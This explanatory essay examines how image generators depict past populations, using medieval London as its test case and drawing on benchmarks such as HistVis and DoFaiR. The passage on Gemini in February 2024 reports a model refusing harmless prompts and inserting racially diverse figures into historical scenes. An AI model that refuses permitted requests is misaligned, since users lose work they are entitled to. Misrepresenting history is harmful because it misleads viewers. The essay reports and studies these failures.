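# How generative models should depict historical populations when the demographic evidence is contested

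## What does a picture or description of past people claim?

Generative models produce text or pictures from a written request, called a prompt. People use them to make school material, short videos and illustrations set in the past, often in places where historians and archaeologists disagree about who lived there. A fair depiction leaves out people whom the evidence does not place in the scene and does not reduce a varied population to one stock type. Medieval England is a useful test of both requirements because scholars interpret its tax records, skeletons and ancient DNA differently when working out who lived there.

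A text-to-image model learns from a huge collection of pictures paired with words. In one common design, the diffusion model, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, each of which moves the picture closer to what usually accompanied the prompt's words in training. A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word fragment is likely to come next and picking one. Products often combine the two in sequence. When Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, typed "generate a banana" into OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3, a language model first turned the request into a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background, and the image was generated from that paragraph. Unless a developer adds a search tool, neither process checks historical sources. The media scholar Roland Meyer, whose views DIZH's *AI generated history videos between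 entertainment and danger* (2025) summarises, holds that such systems reproduce how people imagine an era.

Suppose someone requests "a London street in 1350", a year or so after the Black Death passed through the city. A written answer could be "People walked down Cheapside between the shops", which doesn't specify anyone's age, colouring or clothes. It is much harder to leave these details out of a picture. The philosopher Robert Hopkins argues in *Explaining Depiction* that a picture cannot show something as simply a table. It has to show a table of some fairly definite sort, perhaps three-legged with a square top. Likewise, a picture of "a person" ends up showing somebody of a fairly definite build, age, dress and complexion. Some vagueness is possible, though Hopkins admits that its limit is hard to state. An artist can pull a hood over someone's hair, turn a walker's back to the viewer,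 or hide the far end of the street in fog, but doing this to everyone would leave a picture that hardly shows a street with people in it.

Hopkins also points out that every picture shows its subject from some point of view, which in a crowd scene determines who is central. Some people are large enough for a viewer to read their faces, while others are tiny figures in the background. Ten pictures might each contain the right mixture of people and still put the same sort of man in the foreground every time. Prose has a similar problem because a narrator chooses whom to mention first, and a paragraph that describes hair and skin makes the same commitments as a painting. Some products expand the user's prompt before generating an image, and the expanded wording settles much of this in advance. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) identifies that step as one source of demographic assumptions,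 especially where the user has left such details open.

### Four kinds of request

Whether a picture is accurate depends on what its maker meant it to show. The same painting of a bearded man in a furred gown may be a good likeness of an alderman, a bad likeness of his brother, and a sound illustration of how aldermen dressed. A request to depict past people may be for a named person, a documented group, a generic scene or an explicit fiction, and accuracy means something different for each.

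"Edward III in 1350" names a person, so in principle an accurate picture has to look like him, a man in his late thirties with a particular face. For most named people of the fourteenth century, though, nobody knows the face. Hopkins discusses a Leonardo drawing of St Anne, which gives her features she may never have had. He prefers to say that the drawing depicts some woman and represents Anne non-pictorially. A generated portrait of a named but obscure Londoner is in the same position. Its dress and setting can be accurate, but its face can only be plausible, and a name in the caption makes the portrait seem based on more evidence than it is.

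A reconstructed face can also go out of date. Ashworth's *The changing story of the Beachy Head Woman* describes three origins proposed for one Roman-era skeleton from southern England. Researchers first suggested recent sub-Saharan African ancestry, and the Natural History Museum's *New genetic analysis of a Roman individual, Beachy Head Woman* reports that this finding informed a display at Eastbourne Museum. Later work, on poorly preserved DNA, pointed to the Mediterranean, possibly Cyprus. Better sequencing then matched her to the rural population of Roman-era Britain and predicted light skin, blue eyes and fair hair, which were used in an updated digital reconstruction of her face. A colour reconstruction needs a skin tone at every stage, whereas a written label could have read "origin uncertain" the whole time.

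Requests for a documented group are easier to judge, because a rule or record fixes who belongs. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) built the DivBench test set around this idea in *Beyond Overcorrection*. Some of its sixty prompts, such as "farmer", leave gender and race open. In others, a word ("actress"), an institution's rule (only baptised males can become pope) or the historical record (no woman has been US president) settles the matter. An accurate picture stays within the known membership, which does not always favour men. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) uses a historical prompt about programmers for which the accurate picture contains only women. A method designed to balance the sexes did so, which met an equal-shares standard but made the result historically inaccurate.

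Some groups are less well documented than they appear. DivBench lists "medieval European peasant" along with "samurai" among the prompts whose race is fixed. That may be close enough for most villages. But the rule about popes rests on church law and a list of names, and nobody kept a list of peasants by ancestry. Treating the two as equally certain rules out exceptions among peasants that should only be considered unlikely.

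"A London street in 1350" describes a generic scene, specifying only a place and a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) contrasts portraits with genre pictures, which similarly represent a kind of thing but no particular instance of it. A single picture of such a scene is accurate if some London street that year could have looked like it. The street could have one Genoese merchant or none, or everyone on it could happen to be under thirty. But a viewer who asks for a generic scene usually wants to know what was typical, which one picture cannot show. Each picture therefore has to be possible, and a set of them has to be representative. Baum and Villasenor apply the second requirement to the present when they write that "a street scene in Reykjavik" and "a street scene in Tokyo" should yield the mix of ethnicities typical of each city.

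A picture presented as fiction should be judged against its story. Historical evidence is no objection to a dragon over Cheapside, though a user may still want accurate shopfronts, since a story can use a real setting and change only part of it. This holds only if both maker and audience know the picture is fiction. That is obvious in a clip of Stalin stealing chips from McDonald's, one of DIZH's examples, but not in the popular videos that show viewers what it might be like to wake up in plague-time London or in Pompeii. In the BBC's *'Amateur and dangerous'*, one creator of such videos, Dan, answers historians' complaints by calling his work "more like artistic interpretations rather than strict documentaries". That would be a good defence if viewers understood his work that way, but the archaeologist Hannah Platts noticed commenters who seemed unaware that the videos were not based on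 historical fact. Dan labels every video as AI-made, but viewers can't tell from that label whether he is offering it as history.

### Birthplace, ancestry, appearance, legal status and identity

Even when the kind of request is settled, "who was in the street" can refer to several things, including people's birthplace, ancestry and appearance. Suppose a woman called Alice keeps a shop off Cheapside in the 1380s. She was born in Bruges in 1355, while her father, a London wool merchant, was trading there. Her ancestry, meaning the populations her family came from, is English except for one great-grandfather who came from Tunis by way of Genoa. She has light brown hair and a complexion that nobody in the parish remarks on.

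None of these alone determines her legal status. According to a summary in the Maryland State Archives, *A Statute for those who are born in Parts beyond Sea*, dated 1350, let children born outside the king's allegiance inherit if their parents were within that allegiance at the time of the birth. Alice can therefore inherit her father's house even though she was born in Bruges. She considers herself a Londoner, though she still swears in Flemish.

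Each kind of evidence would reveal different facts about Alice. The chemistry of her tooth enamel (isotope analysis) might show that she spent her childhood elsewhere, which archaeologists call mobility, but it could not identify her great-grandfather. Ancient DNA, genetic material recovered from old remains, might show his contribution, since he accounts for about an eighth of her ancestry, but it would not show her childhood in Bruges. A painter who saw her at the shop door would record neither the childhood nor the great-grandfather. Part of the dispute over the ancestry of skeletons from London's plague cemeteries is how much the shape of a skull can reveal about any of this.

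Evidence of a person's ancestry or origin may not establish what they looked like. Antiquity's *Ancient DNA reveals West African ancestry in early medieval England* (2025) describes two unrelated people buried in seventh-century cemeteries on the south coast, both with recent West African ancestors, probably grandparents. They could have had a range of appearances and spent their whole childhoods in England. The list for a 1483 London tax on first-generation immigrants describes Benedict Calaman and his wife Antonia as "de India", according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*. The phrase is a clerk's description of their origin, from a time when Europeans used "India" loosely, and it doesn't mention complexion. An illustrator who gives Antonia brown skin is therefore making an inference, though perhaps a good one.

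Modern racial categories do not line up with these distinctions. Researchers who audit generated pictures of the past use them largely because the software that counts faces needs a fixed list of labels. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, ran a face classifier over generated scenes set from the seventeenth century onward, with seven labels: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. DivBench has four: African, East-Asian, Indian and Western. A Syrian merchant would fit "Middle Eastern" on the first list but would have to be counted under another group's label on the second. "Latino", a term from the modern United States, has no clear meaning for most faces in a seventeenth-century kitchen. Both teams acknowledge that their categories simplify.

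Londoners of the time used different categories. In a chapter reposted on the history site Brewminate, Matthew Davies explains that an "alien" was someone born outside the realm, while a "foreign" was usually a migrant from elsewhere in England who was not a citizen of London. So a tailor from York was foreign and a weaver from Ghent was an alien. A modern audit would probably label both White and lose a distinction that mattered to the city's guilds and courts. Alien birth did not rule out citizenship. British History Online's *Introduction* to the purchase of London citizenship cites royal ordinances of 1285 that opened it to "good and sufficient" alien merchants, and mentions two skinners, English "foreigners", who had to pay 26s 8d and 21s for theirs.

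Skin colour is still relevant. Medieval people could see it, and today's viewers will interpret generated faces using today's categories, whatever the maker intended. Those categories are useful for checking what a model generates, but much less useful for describing who the people were.

### Two errors, and what calibration means

Anachronistic insertion means putting people, objects or social patterns into a past setting where the evidence does not support them. Fake History Hunter's *AI review* (2026) found a clear case in an AI-made video of medieval London, which combines the old London Bridge, with its houses, and the nineteenth-century Tower Bridge. Insertions of people can be nearly as clear, as with the racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War that Google's Gemini produced in 2024. But they are often harder to judge, because evidence about a population seldom rules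 out a person as firmly as a construction date rules out a bridge.

A flattened stereotype shows a varied past population as copies of one expected type. Elizabeth Frood, a professor of Egyptology, saw this in a video about a child in Egypt in 1250 BC. She told the BBC that such videos "homogenise complex ancient worlds" and that viewers may not realise they are seeing one snapshot from thousands of years. Flattening can involve age as well as race. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that, when prompts gave no demographic details, every model over-represented faces under forty, and most also over-represented people whom the study's software classed as White. A London street drawn with those defaults would leave out many of its older inhabitants, regardless of how it depicted ancestry.

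The two errors can occur together. If every picture of the street includes the same token outsider in the same corner, the set may both overstate how common such people were and reduce them to a type. Friedrich and colleagues measure two related errors, under-diversification and over-diversification. They also count changing a trait that the user specified as over-diversification, which is a failure to follow the request and need not involve the past.

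Some of these faults are invisible in a single picture, because one old man or one foreign merchant proves nothing. The fair test is whether many outputs are calibrated, meaning that things appear about as often as the evidence makes them probable. When a good forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it should rain on about three in ten of those days. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in ten on a London street was over sixty. About ten of every hundred generated adult passers-by should then be over sixty. If none were, the model would be flattening the population, and fifty would be far too many, but any one picture could contain three or none without fault.

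For the present day, researchers can run this comparison against a census. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) did so for the United States, using prompts built on surnames, places and occupations. Across the models, pictures of a software developer came fairly close to the census, partly because they reproduced the low share of Black and Hispanic people in that occupation. A close match therefore does not show that the underlying situation is fair. Google's Imagen-4 Fast, however, fell short of the census share of Black people on every prompt where that share exceeded 5 per cent.

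Nobody took a census of London in 1350, so the shares used for comparison, called a reference distribution, have to come from the kind of partial evidence that Alice would have left. The choice of reference distribution can decide whether a set of pictures is judged accurate, as it did for the women programmers. Where scholars' estimates differ, the same hundred pictures could match one estimate but not another.

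## Why do image generators get past populations wrong?

The faces in an ordinary generated picture of London in 1350 depend on the developer's training images, their captions, how the model chooses among possible images, and any wording the product adds to the user's request. They are not based on an estimate of who lived there. Any of these four factors can introduce errors, and developers who corrected one error have sometimes caused another.

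### Pictures made long after the event

There are no photographs from the fourteenth century. A model can learn from the period's own art, such as manuscript paintings and tomb effigies, but the internet almost certainly holds many more Victorian history paintings, film stills, game screenshots and photographs of people in costume. These show what a later artist or casting director thought the period looked like. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which describes how the company prepared the data for its 2022 image generator, such models tend to match the distribution of their training data, including its biases. A model that matched this data perfectly would mostly reproduce later depictions of the Middle Ages.

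Warkus (2026), in *Wenn die Wahrheit egal ist*, discusses a generated tavern scene from a short history programme by the German broadcaster ZDF. It shows men in capes and three-cornered hats plotting against British rule in Boston in 1773, by candlelight and in a haze of pipe smoke. Warkus grants that the scene looks quite plausible, but argues that such footage reveals more about the imagery of pop culture than about the events.

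A much-copied picture can also have extra influence on a model. When OpenAI ran 50,000 prompts from its training set through a model, a few hundred of the results reproduced a training image, and all of those images had many near-copies in the data. The company then removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset. That would reduce the number of reproductions of a famous painting of a medieval market, but it would not remove other pictures whose artists had borrowed from it.

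Developers also remove pictures, which can change who appears in the training data. OpenAI filtered out violent and sexual images before training. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, and one trained on filtered data drew almost only men. The filters had made the word "woman" 14 per cent rarer in captions and the word "man" 6 per cent rarer. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters might be biased.

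OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures extra weight. In its toy example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Cats now make up two-thirds of what remains, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. On the real data, this method cut the change in the frequency of both words to about 1 per cent. But it can only restore the balance of the original collection, so if nine in ten of the medieval merchants in that collection were bearded men from costume dramas, the reweighted collection would have the same proportion.

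### Captions without dates

A model can learn what a particular year looked like only if captions mention years, or at least periods and places. A re-enactor's photograph might be captioned "medieval merchant at market", with no mention that it was taken in Nottingham in 2014. A film still usually comes with the film's title and the actor's name. From captions like these, a model can learn to associate "medieval" with wool hoods and mud, but it has little to help it tell 900 from 1450 or York from Prague.

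Image generators handle dates badly, though it is uncertain how often the captions they learn from leave out the date. In *TempViz* (2026), human raters checked whether generated pictures suited the time stated in the prompt. Accuracy was low overall, and no model passed 75 per cent even on landscapes and animals. Models that drew cleaner pictures were not reliably better at getting the time right. The study did not trace these failures to captions, which are only one plausible cause.

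A word in a prompt can also add things that usually accompanied it in training. In one pair of images in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), adding "Japanese" to the description of an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park changed both his face and the blurred park behind him. In another pair, the prompt described a guitarist as Asian or African but didn't specify the ethnicity of the violinist beside him. The violinist also looked Asian when the guitarist was described as Asian, but "African" had no such effect. A user who adds one Genoese merchant to a London street may therefore find that the neighbours or the architecture look Italian too.

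### The likeliest face and the even spread

Suppose that 5 per cent of a town's adults belonged to a minority, and that a model had learned this share exactly. It could still draw the town wrongly, because there are several ways to turn a share into portraits. The table gives the expected result for 1,000 portraits.

| How the model chooses each face | Majority | Minority | Five other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
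| In proportion to the shares | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Always the likeliest face | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| In proportion to the squared shares | 997 | 3 | 0 |
| Evenly over seven groups | 143 | 143 | 714 |

Only the top row is calibrated, and even there the minority's count would vary by chance, usually between about 36 and 64. A model that always draws the most likely face never shows the minority, though no single portrait would look wrong.

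Real generators fall somewhere between the top two rows. The squared shares show the effect that a modest preference for typical results can have. Lowering a language model's randomness setting from 1 to 0.5 has exactly this effect on its choice of words. Many diffusion models have a comparable control, called guidance, that pushes each picture closer to what the prompt suggests but makes the pictures somewhat less varied.

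Baum and Villasenor observed the effect in DALL·E 3 in the spring of 2024. They asked for "a successful person" twenty times and got twenty people who appeared to be white, male and young. If one picture in five normally showed someone who didn't fit that description, twenty in a row that did would occur about once in 87 attempts. They also read the expanded prompts that the language model had passed to the image generator. None of them mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, so the image generator had supplied those details itself.

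An even spread errs in the opposite direction. It shows the minority almost three times as often as its share warrants and fills 714 of the 1,000 portraits with people from groups that the evidence does not place in the town. The error is more obvious in crowds. In a picture of six people drawn in proportion to the shares, all six would belong to the majority about 74 per cent of the time. With an even spread over seven groups, that would happen about once in 118,000 pictures.

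### OpenAI's diversity instructions

By default, image generators also depicted too narrow a range of people in present-day scenes. One solution is a diversity instruction, which is text added to a prompt to ask for people of varied race or gender. OpenAI's documents show how its approach developed.

On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique for DALL·E 2, applied whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* gives the aim as reflecting "the diversity of the world's population". In OpenAI's tests, users were twelve times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. The tests measured variety, because the complaint at the time was a lack of it, but not whether the variety suited the scene. The world's population is a poor reference distribution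 for any one town, let alone a medieval one.

In DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, GPT-4 rewrote users' requests. During early testing, OpenAI found that pictures of people tended to show young white women, so it tuned the rewriting step to specify more diverse people. It chose to depict groups whose make-up the user had not specified "in a more diverse manner". OpenAI also tested a second rewriting pass by GPT-4, which raised an internal score of how well the rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted from 64.0 with tuned instructions alone to 75.3. It launched with the tuned instructions alone, partly because the extra pass took time.

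As a side effect, a request for tiny potato kings ruling a potato kingdom produced a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potato citizens. OpenAI called this over-grounding and warned that its choices might not match the make-up of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

Over-grounding matters for history because the system rewrote prompts that left people's attributes unstated. "A Viking warrior" does not mention race, so by that test it is as open as "a firefighter". But the word "Viking" already narrows the plausible attributes a good deal. A check for missing adjectives would not pick this up, because it depends on historical knowledge.

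In *How ChatGPT has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright*, Conitzer and Leben (2024) quote the instructions ChatGPT had for generating images in December 2023. ChatGPT was to state a descent and a gender for each person in a picture, and to "use all possible different DESCENTS with EQUAL probability". The examples were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. If the system had used only those six, a third of the people pictured would have been white, because the list included both "Caucasian" and "White", and none would have been East Asian. The same rule required choices to be "grounded in reality", which is hard to reconcile with equal probability in most places. Conitzer and Leben point out that equal shares of the five racial groups in the US census would make 20 per cent of pictured doctors Black, when about 6 per cent of American doctors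 are.

*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's round-up of complaints, describes a case a developer saw in January 2024. A request for a picture of a child called Kate making pizza with friends was rewritten to make the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, five of the six examples in the rule. By then, Conitzer had noticed that the equal-probability rule was gone from ChatGPT's instructions. The two philosophers knew of no reason from OpenAI for the change.

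Some wording still triggered diversity after the rule was removed. A few months later, Baum and Villasenor found that "a group of rich people" led DALL·E 3's language model to write "a diverse group" into the prompt, while "rich people" did not. Just under half of the twenty pictures from the longer request showed some diversity. Someone illustrating the Middle Ages might therefore have gotten a more diverse set of people by asking for "a group of monks" than for "monks."

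### Gemini in February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people, using the Imagen 2 model. About three weeks later, users on X were sharing its pictures of non-white Vikings, non-white American Founding Fathers and, most notoriously, racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* also reports claims that Gemini changed people's race when users explicitly asked for a white person, and that it refused to draw white or Black people at all. Popular Science could not reproduce the broader claims, and users' experiences varied widely. The pictures spread fastest among right-wing users, some of whom took them as proof of a plot against white people.

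Jack Krawczyk, the senior director in charge of the product, defended the general approach as reflecting Google's "global user base" but conceded that "historical contexts have more nuance to them". On Wednesday 21 February Google acknowledged that the feature was missing the mark, and on Thursday morning it suspended the generation of images of people. Gemini would not generate any images when Popular Science tried it that day.

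On 23 February 2024, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, which describes two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want one ethnicity every time. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, treating harmless prompts as sensitive and refusing them.

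Together the two faults explain most of the users' complaints. The tuning could make the model put the wrong people in a historical scene, and the caution could make it refuse a user who then asked for a white Viking to correct the mistake. Raghavan wrote that such a user "should absolutely get" an accurate response, and that Google had not wanted to refuse pictures of any group. He did not explain how the tuning worked. Google may have added words to prompts, as OpenAI did, changed the model through further training, or done both, so blaming a diversity instruction added to prompts would be a guess.

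His wording also covers only the easy part of the problem, cases such as Nazi soldiers that should *clearly* not show a range. A developer could fix every such case with a list of exceptions and still not know how much of a range to show on a London street in 1350. Meta's image generator had made similar errors, drawing racially diverse Founding Fathers, as Baum and Villasenor note.

### What happens to a prompt now

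In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o. The new generator is autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, much as a language model produces text. In principle, what the model learned from text about the Hanseatic League, a federation of north German trading towns, can now affect how it draws a Hanseatic merchant.

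Some image generators still rewrite users' prompts. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, the chat model (its example is GPT-5.5) automatically revises the prompt for better results and returns the new wording with the picture. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, companies that use DALL·E 3 through Microsoft cannot switch the rewriting off, and the same prompt can lead to many different images. Rewriting helps when a request is vague but can do harm when a user wants something exact. In research summarised by Microsoft Research and cited by Popular AI, 1,891 people tried to reproduce a target picture, and automatic revision removed 58 per cent of the advantage that DALL·E 3 otherwise had over DALL·E 2.

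Newer systems also reason and search before they draw. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can consult the live web and turn a short request into a "well-researched and thought-through final image". The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* reports that the time spent reasoning depends on the mode selected, and that extended outputs with thinking are for paying customers. OpenAI also trained the thinking mode to turn requests that break its rules into acceptable ones. On prompts designed to elicit forbidden pictures, 6.7 per cent of its images broke the rules, against 22.0 per cent in the ordinary mode. This is good for safety, but it may add another round of editing to historical scenes such as a medieval execution.

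Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) both advertise "historically accurate scenes" but list world knowledge and factuality among the models' remaining weaknesses. The 2026 card compares the model with and without thinking and search, using chess-style ratings that Google DeepMind calculated from side-by-side human judgements. With thinking and search, the model's rating for the accuracy of infographics rose from 1,074 to 1,114. Its rating for overall preference rose from 1,073 to 1,079, which is within the margin of error. Search seems to help with facts that a rater can check, but the card gives no separate result for historical scenes.

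Some models can look up pictures as well as text. According to Schmid's *Developer Guide* (2026), the model behind Google's Nano Banana 2 can retrieve real images from the web and use them as visual context while generating. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* includes the example of a quetzal, a Central American bird, for which this should work very well because the web has photographs of quetzals. A search for "London street 1350" would mostly find the same paintings, film stills and costumed crowds that were in the training data, along with other people's generated pictures.

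Retrieved text carries its own risks. In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), the historian Lorna Waddington recounts asking ChatGPT when *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938, was published. In one session, it gave her a supposedly scholarly link that opened a neo-Nazi edition of the book, with a preface honouring its publisher as a martyr. She spotted the problem only because she already knew the material.

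A reasoning system could also check its own draft and remove mistakes, if it can recognise them. Two tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, suggest that this is still difficult. *AnachroBench* (2026) used photographs with objects inserted from the wrong setting. The insertions barely affected the models' ability to identify what was in the picture, but made them much worse at relating the objects to the stated place and time. In *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), which asked about historical artefacts, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 58.7 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since, and both tests concern objects, which are easier to judge than people.

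### Whether the old failures still occur

Crude insertions seem to have become rarer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a test of "ahistorical and unrealistic bias" using prompts such as "The founding fathers", which do not mention race but refer to people whose race is historically settled. DALL·E 3 produced the expected attributes 92 per cent of the time, and the GPT-4o generator did so 97 per cent of the time. If a user explicitly asks for something else, OpenAI expects the model to comply, even if the image is less accurate.

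Default images of present-day people have also become more racially varied. When prompts described individuals without specifying race, a classifier labelled 90 per cent of the people DALL·E 3 generated as White and none as Black, compared with 67 per cent White and 19 per cent Black for the GPT-4o generator. The share of prompts that produced more than one race in twenty tries rose from 52 per cent with DALL·E 3 to 85 per cent with GPT-4o.

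Users still complain. In September 2025 a user of Adobe's Firefly generator reported unwanted demographic mixtures in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions, and a community expert on the forum described similar experiences. Popular AI, which collected that report, calls such cases user reports, not controlled tests. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how the newest systems behave, because OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 and the card for its successor, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, give results for safety violations but none for demographic or historical accuracy.

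The 2025 test has a more basic limitation, which is that it has no category for contested populations. OpenAI sorted prompts into those that should vary, such as "a doctor", where more variety earned a better score, and those that should not vary at all, where the ideal was no variation in twenty tries. A medieval London street fits neither category, because the evidence supports some variety but far from an even spread. A generator that drew the same majority face every time would get full marks on the historical prompts, but it would show nobody from abroad on the London street.

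## How large are the errors in generated historical images?

Two research groups have measured errors across a much wider range of historical scenes than OpenAI's test covered. Both found large errors in models released up to 2024, but their reference figures are too rough to settle how to depict a population whose makeup is disputed, such as medieval London's.

### Period styles and misplaced objects

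De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić presented HistVis, a set of 30,000 generated pictures, at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. They paired 100 activities that people have done in most eras, such as cooking dinner or ploughing a field, with ten periods: every century from the 17th to the 21st, and the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. A typical prompt was "A person listening to music in the 18th century". Three openly available models, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, each generated ten pictures for every combination. Prompts for the same activity differ only in the period, so differences between the pictures show what a model associates with a date.

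The models associated dates with the visual media of the time. A style classifier labelled 93 per cent of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of the 17th century as engravings, and 88 per cent of FLUX.1's and 86 per cent of Stable Diffusion 3's as paintings. For the 1910s, 73 to 82 per cent of each model's pictures were black and white. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion XL for a "photorealistic" image and told it to avoid black and white, the share of engravings among its pictures of the 17th century fell only to 83 per cent. A user who wants to see a street as a passer-by saw it may therefore get something closer to an old print, although the style is not a factual mistake.

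To find anachronisms, the researchers had GPT-4o list modern things that might wrongly appear for each prompt and write a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether a 19th-century listener is using headphones. Three vision-language models answered the questions for every picture, and the majority answer counted. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest rates, with about 15 per cent of its pictures flagged for the 17th and 18th centuries, 20 per cent for the 19th century and 25 per cent for the 1930s. FLUX.1's rate was 12 or 13 per cent in each century. Stable Diffusion XL's stayed below 5 per cent, perhaps because, in imitating old engravings, it also copies the objects in them.

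These rates depend heavily on the choice of activities. All ten of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of someone ironing clothes in the 17th century contained modern ironing equipment. Other prompts asked for a person "communicating using a device" or "navigating using a device", wording that makes a phone likely. Prompts about ploughing and praying would probably have produced fewer errors, so the 20 per cent figure does not apply to 19th-century scenes in general.

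De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also compared the automated check with the judgement of crowd workers, who looked at 1,800 of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures. The automated verdict matched the majority human verdict 75 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often people saw an anachronism. If they saw one in a fifth of the pictures, a detector that never reported any would agree with them 80 per cent of the time. After removing unreliable participants, the researchers also kept only 2,040 of 5,400 answers, enough for a full panel of three on at most 680 pictures.

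The three models that acted as judges also took the test in *AnachroBench*, which inserted modern objects into old photographs. Even after correctly spotting the modern object, GPT-4o rejected the scene as out of period only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and 23 per cent for Llama 3.2. Human evaluators did so 89 per cent of the time. HistVis avoids much of this weakness by asking about particular objects, which the models identify fairly well. But some of its questions need historical judgement, such as whether someone's clothes are typical of the 19th century, and clothing was the item it flagged most often. Its counts of phones and vacuum cleaners are therefore probably more reliable than its count of people in clothes from the wrong period.

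### Who appears, compared with GPT-4o's estimates

FairFace, the seven-label face classifier that De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić used, counted about 930 men and 70 women per thousand pictures that Stable Diffusion XL drew of the 17th century. In the earlier periods, all three models drew mostly White people. Averaged over the periods, FLUX.1's share of White people exceeded the reference share by 68 percentage points in scenes of art, 58 in farming and 19 in urban life. The gender comparisons are harder to use because the paper is inconsistent. According to its text, FLUX.1 drew too many men in scenes of art, but in the accompanying table the share of men is 44 points below the reference share.

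The reference shares are estimates by GPT-4o, because no historical records cover every activity, region and century. HistVis asked it for a breakdown based on "global historical context", without focusing on a specific region such as Europe. The image prompts also name no place, so HistVis compares whatever place the image generator defaulted to with the whole world. If FLUX.1 took "a person plowing a field in the 17th century" to mean a field in Kent, its White ploughman would count towards the error, even though he would be right for Kent. The results are good evidence that the models treat Europe or North America as the default setting for the past, but they don't show whether a model would put the right people in a Kentish field or a London street. They also don't cover the Middle Ages, since the periods start in the 17th century.

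GPT-4o's estimates may also become less reliable further back in time. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared them with statistics from Our World in Data, a public collection of long-run data, for three of the twenty categories of activity. The collection has no figures by race, so they compared the shares of men and women and of each continent. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. For Europe's share in the 19th century, the earliest period in the comparison, GPT-4o was off by 17 points, and the other three language models were off by between 14 and 47. Replacing GPT-4o's estimates with Llama's barely changed the overall results for FLUX.1, but this is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because two models that learned from much the same text could easily make the same mistakes.

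The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They describe the estimates as a coarse starting point that cannot replace historical records or experts. They treat historical plausibility as one axis of evaluation, alongside others such as cultural sensitivity and faithfulness to the prompt, and not as a standard that pictures have to meet. Coarse estimates are good enough where the gaps are large, since an error of 17 points in the reference cannot account for an excess of 68 points. But the argument over London is about much smaller shares, where an error of five points could make an overrepresented group look underrepresented.

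### The cost of a diversity instruction

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a diversity instruction reduces factual accuracy. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 records, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each record names a historical event and a role in it, and lists the groups that took part in that role and the dominant group. GPT-4o proposed the events and roles, then labelled them using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 of the records and judged about 93 per cent of the labels correct. Tying each record to an event largely avoids the problem of missing places in HistVis.

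DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated images of the people in each role, first from a plain prompt and then with one of two diversity instructions. One was to show people from diverse groups. The other was, in effect, that people of any skin colour or race could hold the role. FairFace then labelled the faces.

Wan and colleagues score each picture in four ways. The dominant-group score counts how many of the seven racial groups the picture correctly shows as dominant or not dominant. The involved-group score counts how many it correctly shows as present or absent. An F1 score weighs correct groups against missing and extra ones. The diversity gap is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the record, divided by seven.

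The dominant-group score is easy to misread because a picture with the wrong dominant group can still score 71 per cent. If the record says the dominant group was White and the picture shows mostly Black people, the picture is wrong about those two groups but correctly treats the other five as not dominant, so it scores 5/7. A picture with the right dominant group scores 100 per cent. If every picture and every record had exactly one dominant group, average scores could only fall between 71 and 100 per cent, and they could be converted into the share of pictures that got the dominant group right.

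| Model | Instruction | Dominant-group score (race) | Pictures with the right dominant group, if there is only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | None added | 77.4 | 21% |
| DALL·E 3 | Diverse groups | 72.3 | 3% |
| DALL·E 3 | Any race can hold the role | 72.2 | 3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | None added | 78.2 | 24% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Diverse groups | 76.1 | 16% |
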